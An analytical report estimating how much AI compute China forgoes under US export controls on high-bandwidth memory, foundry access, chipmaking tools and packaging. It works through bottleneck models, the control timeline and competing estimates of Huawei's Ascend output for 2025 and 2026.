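# How much AI compute China forgoes under controls on memory, foundry access, chipmaking tools and packaging

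## What do the controls restrict, and what does it mean for China to forgo compute?

Export controls require companies to get a government license before selling certain goods abroad. The United States uses them to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence, with partial help from allies such as Japan and the Netherlands. The best-known controls cover finished AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, especially those made by the American company Nvidia. Other controls cover what China needs to make such chips at home: the manufacturing services of the Taiwanese company TSMC, a fast kind of memory, chipmaking machines, and some packaging equipment and services. This report covers the controls on those inputs. American officials intend them to leave China with less computing power, or "compute", than it would otherwise have. The size of that loss is hard to establish, partly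 because few analysts publish an estimate of it.

### How an AI chip is put together

"Chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or a finished device with several dies inside. An AI chip is a finished device, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes its main parts. Logic dies do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold the data and feed it to the logic dies. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with fine copper wiring, and the whole assembly goes into one package.

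A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, prints the logic dies onto a round wafer and cuts the wafer up. TSMC does this for Nvidia, and SMIC is the leading foundry in China. No single die can be much larger than about 850 square millimeters, so designers who want more computing power put two or more dies side by side. Large dies also fail more often. If defects fall at random across the wafer and 80% of dies of a given size have no defects, only 64% of dies twice that size will have none. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, used two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each in its Ascend 910C, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. For the newer Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced the die size to about 400 square millimeters. Epoch AI attributes the reduction to yield, the share of dies that work, and that seems right.

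HBM consists of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies stacked and connected vertically through the silicon. Stacking supplies data faster, so the logic die spends less time idle. Three companies dominate the world market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. According to the analyst Ray Wang in *Export Controls and HBM*, the two Korean firms held more than 90% of the market around the end of 2024, and HBM made up about half the cost of an Nvidia H100. China's main hope for producing its own HBM is the memory maker CXMT, which had then only recently begun mass production of HBM2, a generation Samsung had been making since 2016. A smaller Chinese firm, XMC, is also trying to make HBM.

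Joining the logic dies and the memory stacks through an interposer is a form of advanced packaging. TSMC dominates this step too. Wang estimated that it holds about 90% of world capacity for CoWoS, the usual method. The Chinese packaging firms JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics offer something similar, though he found little information on how well it works. A failure at this step can waste good dies and good memory together.

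All of this requires machines, and the big suppliers include ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC therefore prints its advanced dies on older machines by exposing the same layer several times. Many etching and lithography tools are used for logic, memory and packaging, as Wang points out, so a ban on one machine can reduce several inputs at once, which makes tool controls harder to assess than a ban on a part.

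### The controls, by date

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Its foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods made outside the United States. Under the version in the Federal Register (2020), the rule covers a chip made abroad if Huawei or one of its listed affiliates designed it and the foundry uses essential equipment derived from American technology. The foundry then needs a license if it knows the chip is going to one of those companies. TSMC is a Taiwanese company, but its factories rely heavily on American equipment, so it had to stop making Huawei's chips even though they never entered the United States.

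| In force | Stage | What BIS restricts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2020 | Logic dies | Chips that foreign foundries make to Huawei's designs; work already in production could ship until 14 September 2020 |
| October 2022 (issued on the 7th) | Tools | Machines and parts for making advanced chips in China, and some help from American citizens and companies |
| 17 November 2023 (published 25 October) | Tools | Further machines essential to advanced chips |
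| 2 December 2024 (compliance on HBM from 31 December) | Memory, tools | HBM stacks; more machines, including some for making HBM and for packaging |
| 16 January 2025 (compliance from 31 January) | Logic dies, packaging | Logic chips at 16 nanometers or below, which foundries and packagers must presume to be restricted AI chips |
| 19 November 2026 | Logic dies, packaging, rented compute | Most of the remaining ways around that presumption for designers based in China; large-scale remote use of foreign data centers |

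The memory control comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which also describes the tool rules of 2022 and 2023. *United States export control rules on semiconductors and advanced ICs*, a summary by the accounting and advisory firm BDO, gives the date the 2023 rules took effect.

Sources give two different thresholds for the HBM control. The control applies to memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its area, and BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 3.3 instead and reports that China may still buy the old HBM2 under strict checks. The 3.3 figure is probably the limit of a license exception that the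 same rule created for weaker memory. Those checks exclude AI chips, so Huawei cannot lawfully use the exception for its Ascend line.

TSMC was already off limits to Huawei before the 2025 rule. That rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), deals with customers who misdescribe what they are ordering. Earlier guidance had told foundries to be suspicious of a design with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS concluded that a chip below that count could still be restricted, and that a customer could order dies that looked harmless and have another firm package them into a more powerful product. Foundries must now presume that an advanced logic chip is restricted unless the designer is on an approved or trusted list, or a reliable party vouches for the transistor count of the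 packaged product.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts those routes. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect when it was published on 19 November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted finished chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It loosened them somewhat in January 2026, when a rule in the Federal Register replaced presumed denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200.

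The dates in the table are a poor guide to when China began to lose anything. Chinese firms anticipated the December 2024 rule and bought equipment beforehand, and Wang expected the effects to show only in late 2025 or 2026. BIS also imposed the HBM control and new tool controls on the same day, so comparing output before and after can't separate their effects.

### Forgone compute as a difference between two worlds

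Forgone compute is the compute China would have had without a given control, minus the compute it has with it:

forgone compute = compute without the control − compute with the control

The second quantity can be counted, at least in principle. The first is a counterfactual that someone has to construct, which may be why people often quote some other figure in its place.

One substitute is China's actual output. Epoch AI's median forecast is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, which Epoch converts to the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. This production forecast supplies only the second term of the subtraction.

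The gap with Nvidia depends on Nvidia's output as well as on the controls, so it is a poor measure of the compute China forgoes. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year, roughly 25 times as much. If Nvidia doubled its output next year, the gap would roughly double, even if the controls deprived China of no additional chips.

Chinese suppliers also face unmet demand, meaning orders they cannot fill. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer (经济观察报), reports that the president of Hua Hong, a Chinese foundry, told investors in November 2026 that on average it could not meet at least half of its orders. Hua Hong, however, specializes in power-management chips, microcontrollers and flash memory, not AI processors. In October, TSMC's chairman had also described demand for its most advanced processes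 as far beyond what the company could supply, although no American control keeps tools from TSMC. Shortages are currently common across the industry, so some of China's unmet demand comes from the controls and some would exist anyway.

An invented example shows how the four quantities differ. Suppose China can make enough logic dies each year for 3 million H100-equivalents and can package 3 million, but has HBM for only 1 million. It makes 1 million, because a logic die without memory is not an AI chip. HBM is the binding stage, so more capacity at any other stage would not raise output. Now suppose a foreign government bans the sale of packaging machines, and packaging capacity falls to 2 million. Output is still 1 million, so China has forgone no compute because of the ban so far. If Nvidia makes 25 million, China trails it 25 to 1, and if Chinese buyers want 4 million, 3 million of that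 demand goes unmet, but both figures were the same before the ban.

Suppose China's HBM supply then grows to enough for 2.5 million H100-equivalents a year. China would make 2.5 million without the ban and 2 million with it, so the ban now reduces its output by half a million a year. Yet the ratio to Nvidia has improved to 12.5 to 1, which shows that the loss and the gap can move in opposite directions.

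Real counterfactuals are more complicated because people respond to controls. Wang attributes China's lag in HBM and in AI-chip packaging more to years of underinvestment than to export controls. Chinese memory makers had skipped HBM because the market looked small (Samsung dissolved its own HBM team in 2019 for the same reason). If he is right, CXMT would have been behind in 2025 under any American policy, so the controls did not cause all of its lag. The HBM control directly took away the chance to buy from Samsung, the main supplier for Chinese AI chips, but it also gave CXMT a captive market and stronger government backing. Without it, Huawei would probably have kept buying Korean memory, and CXMT would have had less reason to hurry. A fair estimate of the loss therefore starts with the imports China lost and subtracts any extra domestic output the ban prompted, though the size of that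 extra output is mostly guesswork.

### Two units for compute

Adding up different chips requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). A chip's value in H100e is its peak calculation rate divided by that of an Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI takes the rate from total processing performance, a measure in the American regulations that multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. This weighting prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, and both come to 8,000 on the regulatory scale. The H100 scores about 15,800, so an Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100e.

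Dividing Epoch AI's totals by its chip counts gives an average of 0.59 H100e per Huawei chip and 3.9 per Nvidia chip in 2026. The 25-to-1 gap arises because Nvidia ships about four times as many chips and each has nearly seven times the computing power on paper. Epoch AI adds that Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap larger.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and logic, can limit a chip's output more than its calculation speed does. In training, a chip fetches a piece of the model from memory and uses it on many words at once, so the limit is mostly how fast it can calculate. The same holds for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt. In decode, the stage in which it writes the answer, the chip has to go through the model's weights again for each new word or fragment of a word. With 4-bit weights, each byte holds two weights,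 and each weight takes part in about two operations, so serving a single user requires about four operations per byte fetched. Epoch AI's specifications imply that the 950DT, the Ascend 950 variant with HBM, can perform 500 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte. Data centers answer many users together to use that spare capacity, but memory bandwidth often remains the limit.

Bandwidth is therefore a second reasonable unit, and Huawei trails Nvidia by less on this measure. Nvidia's B300 calculates 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT but moves data only twice as fast, at 8 terabytes per second against 4. A rough calculation from Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's product mix puts the combined bandwidth of Huawei's 2026 chips at about 3.9 million terabytes per second. If every Nvidia chip matched the B300, Nvidia's total would be about 47 million, or 12 times Huawei's. The true ratio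 is probably higher, since Nvidia's newer Rubin chips move data faster than the B300.

Counting chips in H100e can hide a loss entirely. Huawei also sells the Ascend 950 as the 950PR, which has the same compute die as the 950DT but probably uses cheaper, slower memory instead of HBM. Its bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, 60% less than the 950DT's. When an HBM shortage pushes Huawei from the 950DT to the 950PR, the H100e count stays the same, even though a company that wants to run a chatbot on the chips loses that bandwidth.

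## How is lost chip output calculated?

Analysts usually estimate how many AI chips China makes in a year from the supply of logic dies and HBM stacks. They estimate how many of each are available, divide by the number one chip needs, and take the smaller result. To find the output lost to a control on one part, they repeat the calculation as if that part were freely available and subtract the original result.

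### The scarcest part sets the output

Written out in full, the model includes packaging as well:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of:

- good logic dies ÷ dies per chip
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- packaging capacity

Good logic dies are those that work when they leave the foundry, so their count already accounts for foundry yield. Packaging capacity is the number of chips the packaging lines can start in a year. Packaging yield is the share of those chips that work after assembly. When a chip fails during assembly, its dies and memory are lost too. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so at a packaging yield of 70%, every 100 working chips use up about 286 dies and 1,143 stacks.

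The same subtraction as for forgone compute then gives the loss from a control:

loss = output with the controlled part freed − actual output

"Freed" means that the part no longer limits production. Output then rises only until the next stage binds, and the loss stops growing there.

The production stage that limits American chip designers' output has changed over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic wafers. They could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, but there was little packaging or memory left to buy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS lines, and memory became the bottleneck. The estimated gain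 from extra packaging would therefore have been large at the start of 2025 and much smaller by the end, so an estimate of lost output needs to specify the date it applies to.

### A worked case: China in 2026

Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, used a model of this kind to forecast how much AI compute China would acquire in 2026. He based his estimate of domestic production on SMIC's wafers.

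| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced wafers | 60,000 a month | 720,000 a year |
| Huawei's share of them | 75% | 540,000 |
| Share of Huawei's wafers used for AI chips | Half | 270,000 |
| Good dies per wafer | 666 mm² dies, mean of three yield reports | About 35 |
| Good dies in the year | | 9.4 million |

A 300-millimeter wafer fits about 80 whole dies of this size, allowing for waste around the edge, so 35 good dies imply a yield of roughly 43%. Writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) give the same figure of 60,000 wafers in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and call it a conservative estimate for 2026.

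The two percentages are less certain because they depend on business decisions. If SMIC gave every advanced wafer to Ascend dies, it would produce about 25 million of them at the same yield. According to Patel and colleagues, it gave them a fairly small share in 2025 because large dies yield poorly and phone processors made better business sense.

At two dies per chip, 9.4 million dies are enough to start 4.7 million Ascend 910Cs. If 70% survive packaging, China gets about 3.3 million working chips. Memory allows far fewer. Seven million HBM stacks would be enough to start 875,000 chips and finish about 0.6 million. Two million stacks, which is what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026, would give about 0.18 million. (CXMT's true output is uncertain.)

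The memory shortage therefore implies a loss of about 2.7 million chips if 7 million memory stacks are available, or 3.1 million chips if only 2 million are. Grunewald did not publish these losses, which come from subtracting one result of the formula from another. Based on Epoch AI's specifications, a 910C is worth about 0.8 H100e, so the loss would be around 2.2 to 2.5 million H100e.

Patel and colleagues did publish both numbers needed for a similar subtraction. They forecast about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs for 2026, and over 5 million if China had enough HBM to use all its leading-edge logic capacity. The difference is at least 4.7 million chips, about 1.5 times the highest figure from Grunewald's inputs, even though both estimates start from about the same SMIC wafer capacity. Different assumptions about yield and the share of wafers going to Ascend could easily explain the gap.

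### What "freed" leaves out

Loss estimates this large assume that China could have bought all the memory it wanted. Starting production of 4.7 million Ascend 910Cs in one year would take 37.6 million HBM stacks, almost three times the 13 million that Patel and colleagues think Chinese firms obtained in total, many of them in a rush before the control took effect. At 16 gigabytes a stack and $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory, the stacks would cost about $9 billion. The world HBM market was about $35 billion in 2025, and the three big suppliers have since nearly sold out.

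Without the control, China would probably have bought a lot of HBM in 2026, but it seems unlikely to have obtained 37.6 million stacks. If it had bought 13 million stacks and made another 7 million at home, it would have produced 1.75 million chips, and the loss would have been about 1.1 million. The estimated loss of 2.7 to 3.1 million chips is therefore better read as a ceiling.

The calculation also puts no limit on packaging capacity. If Chinese firms could start only 2 million packages a year, unlimited memory would raise output to 1.4 million chips. With 7 million stacks as the starting point, the HBM control would then account for a loss of about 0.8 million chips, and firms could not make the other 1.9 million until packaging capacity grew too.

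With 7 million HBM stacks, Huawei could use only 1.75 million of the 9.4 million dies, less than a fifth. It might stockpile some of the rest, but SMIC would have good reason to print phone processors on those wafers instead. The 9.4 million figure makes more sense as what SMIC could supply if memory were available. That makes it the right number for a counterfactual, but a poor forecast of the dies SMIC actually makes.

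Timing can matter as much as any of this. Analysts often quote a factory's capacity at the end of the year, and a wafer started in the autumn may not become a finished chip until the following spring. In its model of Huawei's production, Epoch AI treats forecasts of CXMT's HBM capacity as year-end rates and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. Those two choices reduce its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM by a factor of four. The effect is large because CXMT is forecast to go from 5,000 to 30,000 HBM wafers a month within the year, and wafers started after July are finished too late to count toward 2026 output. SMIC's capacity is growing more slowly. If it rose steadily from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month during 2026, the average would be 52,500, and the logic dies would allow 2.9 million chips instead of the 3.3 million calculated from the year-end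 rate.

The formula also covers only one chip model at a time. Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT uses four HBM stacks and the 910C uses eight, so at the same packaging yield, 2 million suitable stacks would give 350,000 working 950DTs instead of 175,000 910Cs. Each 950DT is slower, so total compute would rise by only about a quarter. The 950DT also needs bigger stacks than the ones Huawei stockpiled from Samsung. The 950PR, which uses cheaper memory, makes up half the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects in 2026. To cover a mix of models, an analyst has to run the formula separately for each one and decide how to divide the logic dies among them.

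Epoch AI's own model calculates chip output from memory supply. It estimates each source of memory, assigns it to a chip that can use it, and assumes that enough dies and packaging exist. Epoch AI acknowledges that its forecasts through 2028 become upper bounds if logic or packaging limits output before memory does. This approach is reasonable for estimating actual output while memory is the scarce part, but without a limit on logic, the model can't be used to estimate maximum output if memory were not a constraint.

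### Carrying the uncertainty through

None of these inputs is known exactly, so Grunewald used a Monte Carlo simulation. He assigned probabilities to a range of possible values for each input. The simulation draws one value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The central estimate is the middle result, and the 90% interval is the range that contains 90% of the results. His central forecast for all the compute China would acquire in 2026, including imports, was equivalent to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000.

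A simulation handles the "smallest of" step better than single best guesses do. Suppose there are enough dies for either 1 million or 3 million chips, with equal probability, and the same is true of memory. Each input is enough for 2 million chips on average, so a calculation from averages gives 2 million. But China makes 3 million only when both inputs are high, and otherwise makes 1 million. If the two inputs are independent, both are high a quarter of the time, so average output is 1.5 million.

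If the supplies of dies and memory were always high or low together, the average would go back up to 2 million, so the estimate depends on whether inputs are assumed to move together. In its study of American chip designers, Epoch AI draws every input independently. That would be harder to defend for China, because some of the same restricted machines make both logic and memory, and obtaining more of them would raise output of both.

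The uncertainty in a loss can also be much wider than the uncertainty in output. With 7 million HBM stacks, output stays at about 0.6 million chips whether SMIC's die yield is 30% or 60%, because memory is still the limit. But the implied loss rises from 1.7 million chips at 30% yield to 3.9 million at 60%. An analyst could know China's actual production almost perfectly and still misestimate the loss by a factor of two, because the loss depends on dies that SMIC may never have made.

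A simulation of lost output has to use the same packaging yield with and without the control in each draw; otherwise, random differences in yield look like an effect of the control. The simulation is also only as accurate as its input ranges. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 study from a newsletter on China and technology, used 200,000 draws to estimate the compute smuggled into China in 2025. The median was initially 240,000 H100e. After news broke of one alleged $2.6 billion scheme, the author raised the lower limit on smuggling, and the median rose to 312,000.

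### Working back from revenue and trade

For companies that publish their accounts, revenue offers a more direct way to count chips. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue from each generation of chip by an estimated average price. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, which is 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is 15% too low. These errors are small for this subject, but the comparison is not a fully independent check, because Epoch AI took his announcement into account when it set its Hopper prices.

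The method also works for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, which reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices, a number it infers from their revenue, leaving roughly 110,000 AI chips. Huawei reports no comparable figure, so Epoch AI's sales data for Huawei combine other analysts' estimates, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025.

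Even perfect sales figures would show only China's actual output. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, counts of finished chips alone don't show which part of the supply chain limits production, so analysts also need data on the suppliers. TSMC reports revenue for each generation of manufacturing process, which Epoch AI can divide by a price per wafer to estimate how many wafers were sold. TSMC's 3-nanometer revenue was $8 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which implies 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis had separately estimated 385,000. SMIC publishes no such revenue figure for its 7-nanometer wafers, which are the ones that matter for estimating China's lost output.

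HBM suppliers' accounts provide indirect evidence of how much memory China gets. Epoch AI estimates the world's HBM supply and subtracts what the four big American chip designers used. The remainder rose to about 38% of supply in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese firms were reportedly stockpiling. On Epoch AI's figures, that would be worth around $2.9 billion, twice its estimate of what Samsung shipped to China in December alone. But the remainder also includes other designers' purchases, unused capacity and any errors in the model, and Epoch AI advises reading it only as a rough indication. The rise is still decent evidence that the stockpiling happened, but it doesn't show reliably how much memory China got.

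Estimating the number of memory stacks from revenue also requires assuming a price. Epoch AI puts Samsung's December shipments at 7 million stacks worth about $1.4 billion. If each held 16 gigabytes, the price was $12.50 a gigabyte. An analyst who knew only the revenue and assumed $15 would get 5.8 million stacks. That undercount of 1.2 million stacks is enough for about 100,000 finished Ascend 910Cs.

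Secret shipments are even harder to count. Analysts allege that two distributors of Samsung chips, CoAsia and Faraday, passed restricted HBM to China. Both publish monthly revenue, so Epoch AI counts their sales above an earlier baseline as smuggled memory and converts the dollars to gigabytes. The result is highly speculative, as Epoch AI says, because a distributor's sales can jump for other reasons. Official trade figures can also miss goods that end up in China. Patel and colleagues point out that Japan and the Netherlands do not match American controls on re-exports, so a restricted machine can reach China through another country. The original exporter's statistics would then show a sale to the intermediate country.

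### Taking chips apart

A teardown can settle questions that accounts cannot. TechInsights (2025), a Canadian firm that dismantles electronics, announced in August that it had analyzed the Ascend 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the firm found logic dies made by TSMC, and components from Samsung and SK Hynix, in several samples. The memory was an older generation of HBM. Physical inspection gives much firmer evidence of where the parts came from than any model could, and it can also confirm the die size and the number of dies and HBM stacks per chip, which the formula needs.

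But teardowns of a few chips are weak evidence about hundreds of thousands, because Huawei may have used TSMC dies in one batch and SMIC dies in the next. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, left open how many of that year's Ascend dies came from each foundry, and thought it possible that SMIC had made few or none. Teardowns also can't show how many dies are in storage waiting for memory.

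### Assumed totals and national counts

McGuire assumed a figure for Huawei's output instead of calculating it from supplies of memory and wafers. He used 1 million AI chips in 2026 as a middle case and 2 million as a high case, then compared the results with Nvidia's expected output. This is a sensible way to test whether Huawei could catch up, because Huawei falls short even in the high case. The method can't show how much output a control prevented, because the assumed figures stay the same if China gets more memory or wafers.

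McGuire's article also shows how estimates can change as they pass between analysts. He cites SemiAnalysis for 200,000 to 300,000 finished Huawei chips in 2025. Three months earlier, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had estimated 805,000 for that year and about 300,000 for 2026. McGuire may have been using an older estimate. Either way, two matching published estimates are weaker evidence when one analyst took the number from the other.

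Another approach is to count all the compute China can use, whoever made it. ChinaTalk added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic chips and computers rented abroad, and reached 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. In the companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino instead estimated the total from the compute that China's AI companies and their customers would need, and got nearly the same result. The agreement is encouraging, but Corvino warns that a count based on demand can miss whole categories of use. Such a total also mixes several years of purchases with production, so it can't replace a year's output in the formula.

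### Counting factory capacity

The remaining method is to estimate output from the machines a company has bought, how many wafers they can process, and what share of those wafers goes to AI chips. Patel and colleagues use this method. It can yield a counterfactual because logic and memory capacity are estimated separately. If one has spare capacity, an analyst can estimate what output would be if the other caught up.

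Output can't be calculated from wafer capacity alone. In September 2025 CXMT could process about 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month, but Patel and colleagues expected it to make only 2 million HBM stacks in all of 2026 because it had not yet installed the tools to convert its lines. Yield figures come mostly from scattered reports, and outsiders have to guess how SMIC divides its wafers among customers. Huawei is also building its own factories, which Patel and colleagues did not include in the figure of 60,000 wafers a month that they and Grunewald both use.

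## How many AI chips does China make under the controls?

Huawei probably made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, roughly half of what all Chinese designers shipped that year. The best forecast for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Huawei doesn't publish shipment figures, and outside estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. For any given counterfactual, underestimating actual output by 600,000 chips means overestimating the loss by the same number.

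### Huawei in 2025

The lowest estimate came from the US government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He was responding to lawmakers who feared that China was gaining ground, Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports.

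Three months later, Patel and colleagues rejected that number. They estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the older 910B, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the newer 910C. The market research firm IDC later counted 812,000 for 2025, according to a Reuters story carried by Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). IDC's count for Cambricon, 116,000, is close to the 117,436 that Cambricon reported, which is mildly reassuring, although IDC may have used Cambricon's accounts. Epoch AI also gives 800,000 for Huawei, but that figure combines other analysts' estimates, so it isn't independent evidence.

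Huawei's revenue also makes the official figure of 200,000 chips hard to believe. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts sales of its AI processors at $7.5 billion in 2025. That comes to about $9,200 per chip if Huawei sold 812,000, but $37,500 if it sold 200,000, which is almost the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's much faster B300. Some of the revenue may have come from circuit boards or whole servers, which would lower the price of the chip itself, but probably not enough to make 200,000 plausible.

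Kessler's 200,000 may count only the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei planned to sell. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a September 2025 Bloomberg story republished by Gulf News, described Huawei's internal plans. Huawei had told customers that it would have 200,000 910Cs to sell by the end of the year, and it was keeping about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. The match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, Kessler's number leaves out both the chips Huawei kept and every 910B.

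McGuire took more care not to underestimate Huawei. He used 400,000 chips for 2025 as his middle case and 800,000 as a deliberately generous one. He described the generous figure as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had already published an estimate of 805,000, so his generous case looks about right for 2025.

### One die or two

An Ascend 910B contains one logic die, and a 910C contains two of the same kind. Each die in a finished chip of either model provides about 0.4 H100e, so the number of dies is a better guide to compute than the number of chips.

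The 300,000 chips in press reports and the 800,000 from analysts are closer than they look, because the first figure counts only 910Cs and the second covers the whole Ascend line. Bloomberg described a Huawei plan for up to 1 million dies in 2025. The 300,000 planned 910Cs would use 600,000 of them, at two dies per chip. If the other 400,000 went into 910Bs, which use one die each, Huawei would have 700,000 chips in all.

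Estimates of total compute still differ. The mix that Patel and colleagues describe would contain about 1.46 million dies, assuming that the chips other than 910Cs were 910Bs. That is 580,000 H100e, against 400,000 for Huawei's 1 million dies. IDC's count doesn't resolve the difference because it isn't broken down by model. If Huawei used only 1 million dies and shipped 812,000 chips, no more than 188,000 could have been 910Cs, fewer than it had promised customers. Either the die figure is too low or IDC also counted weaker Ascend cards.

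Dies can also greatly outnumber finished chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, many of which Huawei could not finish for lack of HBM. If they meant enough silicon for that many complete chips, their forecast implies about 2.5 million dies. McGuire credits their firm, SemiAnalysis, with an estimate of 1.5 million dies, which is the total if each 910C counts as one die rather than two. Using either die count as Huawei's chip output overstates it by a factor of two or three.

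Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four dies each for 2026, which accounts for all 1.6 million dies it expected to use. The 1.6 million included dies already in stock, so it isn't a forecast of SMIC's output that year. The new chip appears to be the Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI lists only two compute dies for the Ascend 950, and the other two may be the small dies that handle input and output.

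### The other Chinese designers

IDC counted 1.65 million AI accelerator cards from Chinese vendors in 2025. Huawei had the most, followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with about 265,000, then Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin with about 116,000 each. Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had 5%, 4% and 3% of the Chinese total, or roughly 50,000 to 83,000 cards each.

Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* includes a table credited to another research firm, TrendForce. Its figures for Nvidia, AMD and every large Chinese vendor match IDC's, so both sets almost certainly come from the same dataset.

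IDC classifies cards by who designed them, regardless of where the parts came from, so a 910C with TSMC dies and Samsung memory counts as Chinese. This is the right way to measure the compute China obtained, but it overstates what Chinese factories could have supplied alone.

Huawei accounted for about half of Chinese vendors' AI chip shipments in 2025 and a larger share of their compute, which Epoch AI puts at 80%. If that share holds in 2026, Epoch AI's forecast of 880,000 H100e for Huawei implies about 1.1 million H100e for all Chinese designers. The true total could well be higher. If the other designers again ship as many chips as Huawei, an 80% share for Huawei would mean their chips average only about 0.15 H100e each, which seems low even if many are cheap cards.

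### Epoch AI's forecast for 2026

The unit counts below come from Epoch AI's model of Huawei's memory supply. The H100e column converts them at about 0.8 H100e per 910C and 0.5 per 950, and it adds up to the total Epoch AI published.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM left in Huawei's stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
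| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to be 23 million H100e.

The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is Huawei's own target. RTHK (2026), the Hong Kong broadcaster, reported it in March, citing two insiders who said that mass production would begin in April and full shipments in the second half of the year. Epoch AI took the number from a later Tom's Hardware report, and notes that its total agrees closely with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total is itself a Huawei target.

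Huawei also had little time to make up for a slow start. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that SMIC takes about eight months to get from a blank wafer to a packaged Ascend, compared with around three months at TSMC for similar processes. On that schedule, a chip finished by the end of December started as a wafer by the end of April. The insiders' "mass production" in April must therefore refer to a later step than starting wafers, or there would be hardly any chips to ship before the winter. (Epoch AI dates volume production of the 950PR to the first quarter.)

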